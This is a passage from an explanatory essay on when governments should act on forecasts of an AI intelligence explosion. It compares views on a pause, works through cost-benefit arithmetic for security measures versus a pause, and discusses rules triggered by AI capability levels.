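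Amodei still rejects a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If those talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If it takes a few months, the United States can use part of its lead to do it. If it takes many years, as Lifland believes, no American lead is long enough and only an international agreement would work.

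The AI Futures Project has published such a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *View* compares the plan's picture of cooperating world leaders to a fairy tale, but notes that existing AI could support years of economic growth during the pause.

### When the date is wrong

A government that acts on a forecast date that proves too early can lose political support as well as money. The six-month pause that the 2023 letter requested would have ended that autumn, about three years before METR found AI speeding up research at Anthropic. The pause might have produced useful safety rules, but it would also have used up political support before the danger described in the letter had arrived. Companies might have kept buying chips during the pause and then trained much larger models as soon as it ended. Lighthill's case suggests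 that disappointment with a forecast can also discredit useful work.

Acting too late also causes problems. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations and were still arguing about them a year after ChatGPT appeared. If AI progress were faster, AI systems could be doing most AI research by the end of a similar delay.

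People who forecast different dates for an intelligence explosion can still agree on some measures, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an explosion within two years would cause $10 trillion of harm if nobody prepared. Better security and outside evaluators would cost $5 billion and reduce the harm by 1%, or $100 billion, so they are worth buying if the chance of an explosion in that time is above 5%. A pause would cost $1 trillion in delayed benefits and reduce the harm by 20%, or $2 trillion, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 30% and someone who puts it at 70% should both support the security and evaluators, but only the second should support the pause.

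The size of the possible harm matters as much as the date. If the harm were $100 trillion, the pause would be worthwhile at a 5% chance of an explosion. People who fear extinction would put the harm higher, so they can support a pause even if they think an explosion in the next two years is unlikely. Their opponents may doubt that a pause would reduce the harm, since a rival could continue.

Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and include a fallback if it does not. Governments could do this by tying rules to what AI systems can do, so that a waiting period or an inspection starts when a model reaches some level of research ability, in whatever year that happens. Such rules need tests that can detect that level in time. This is hard when models outgrow tests as quickly as they outgrew METR's first tasks, and when companies' internal models are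 stronger than the ones outsiders can test.
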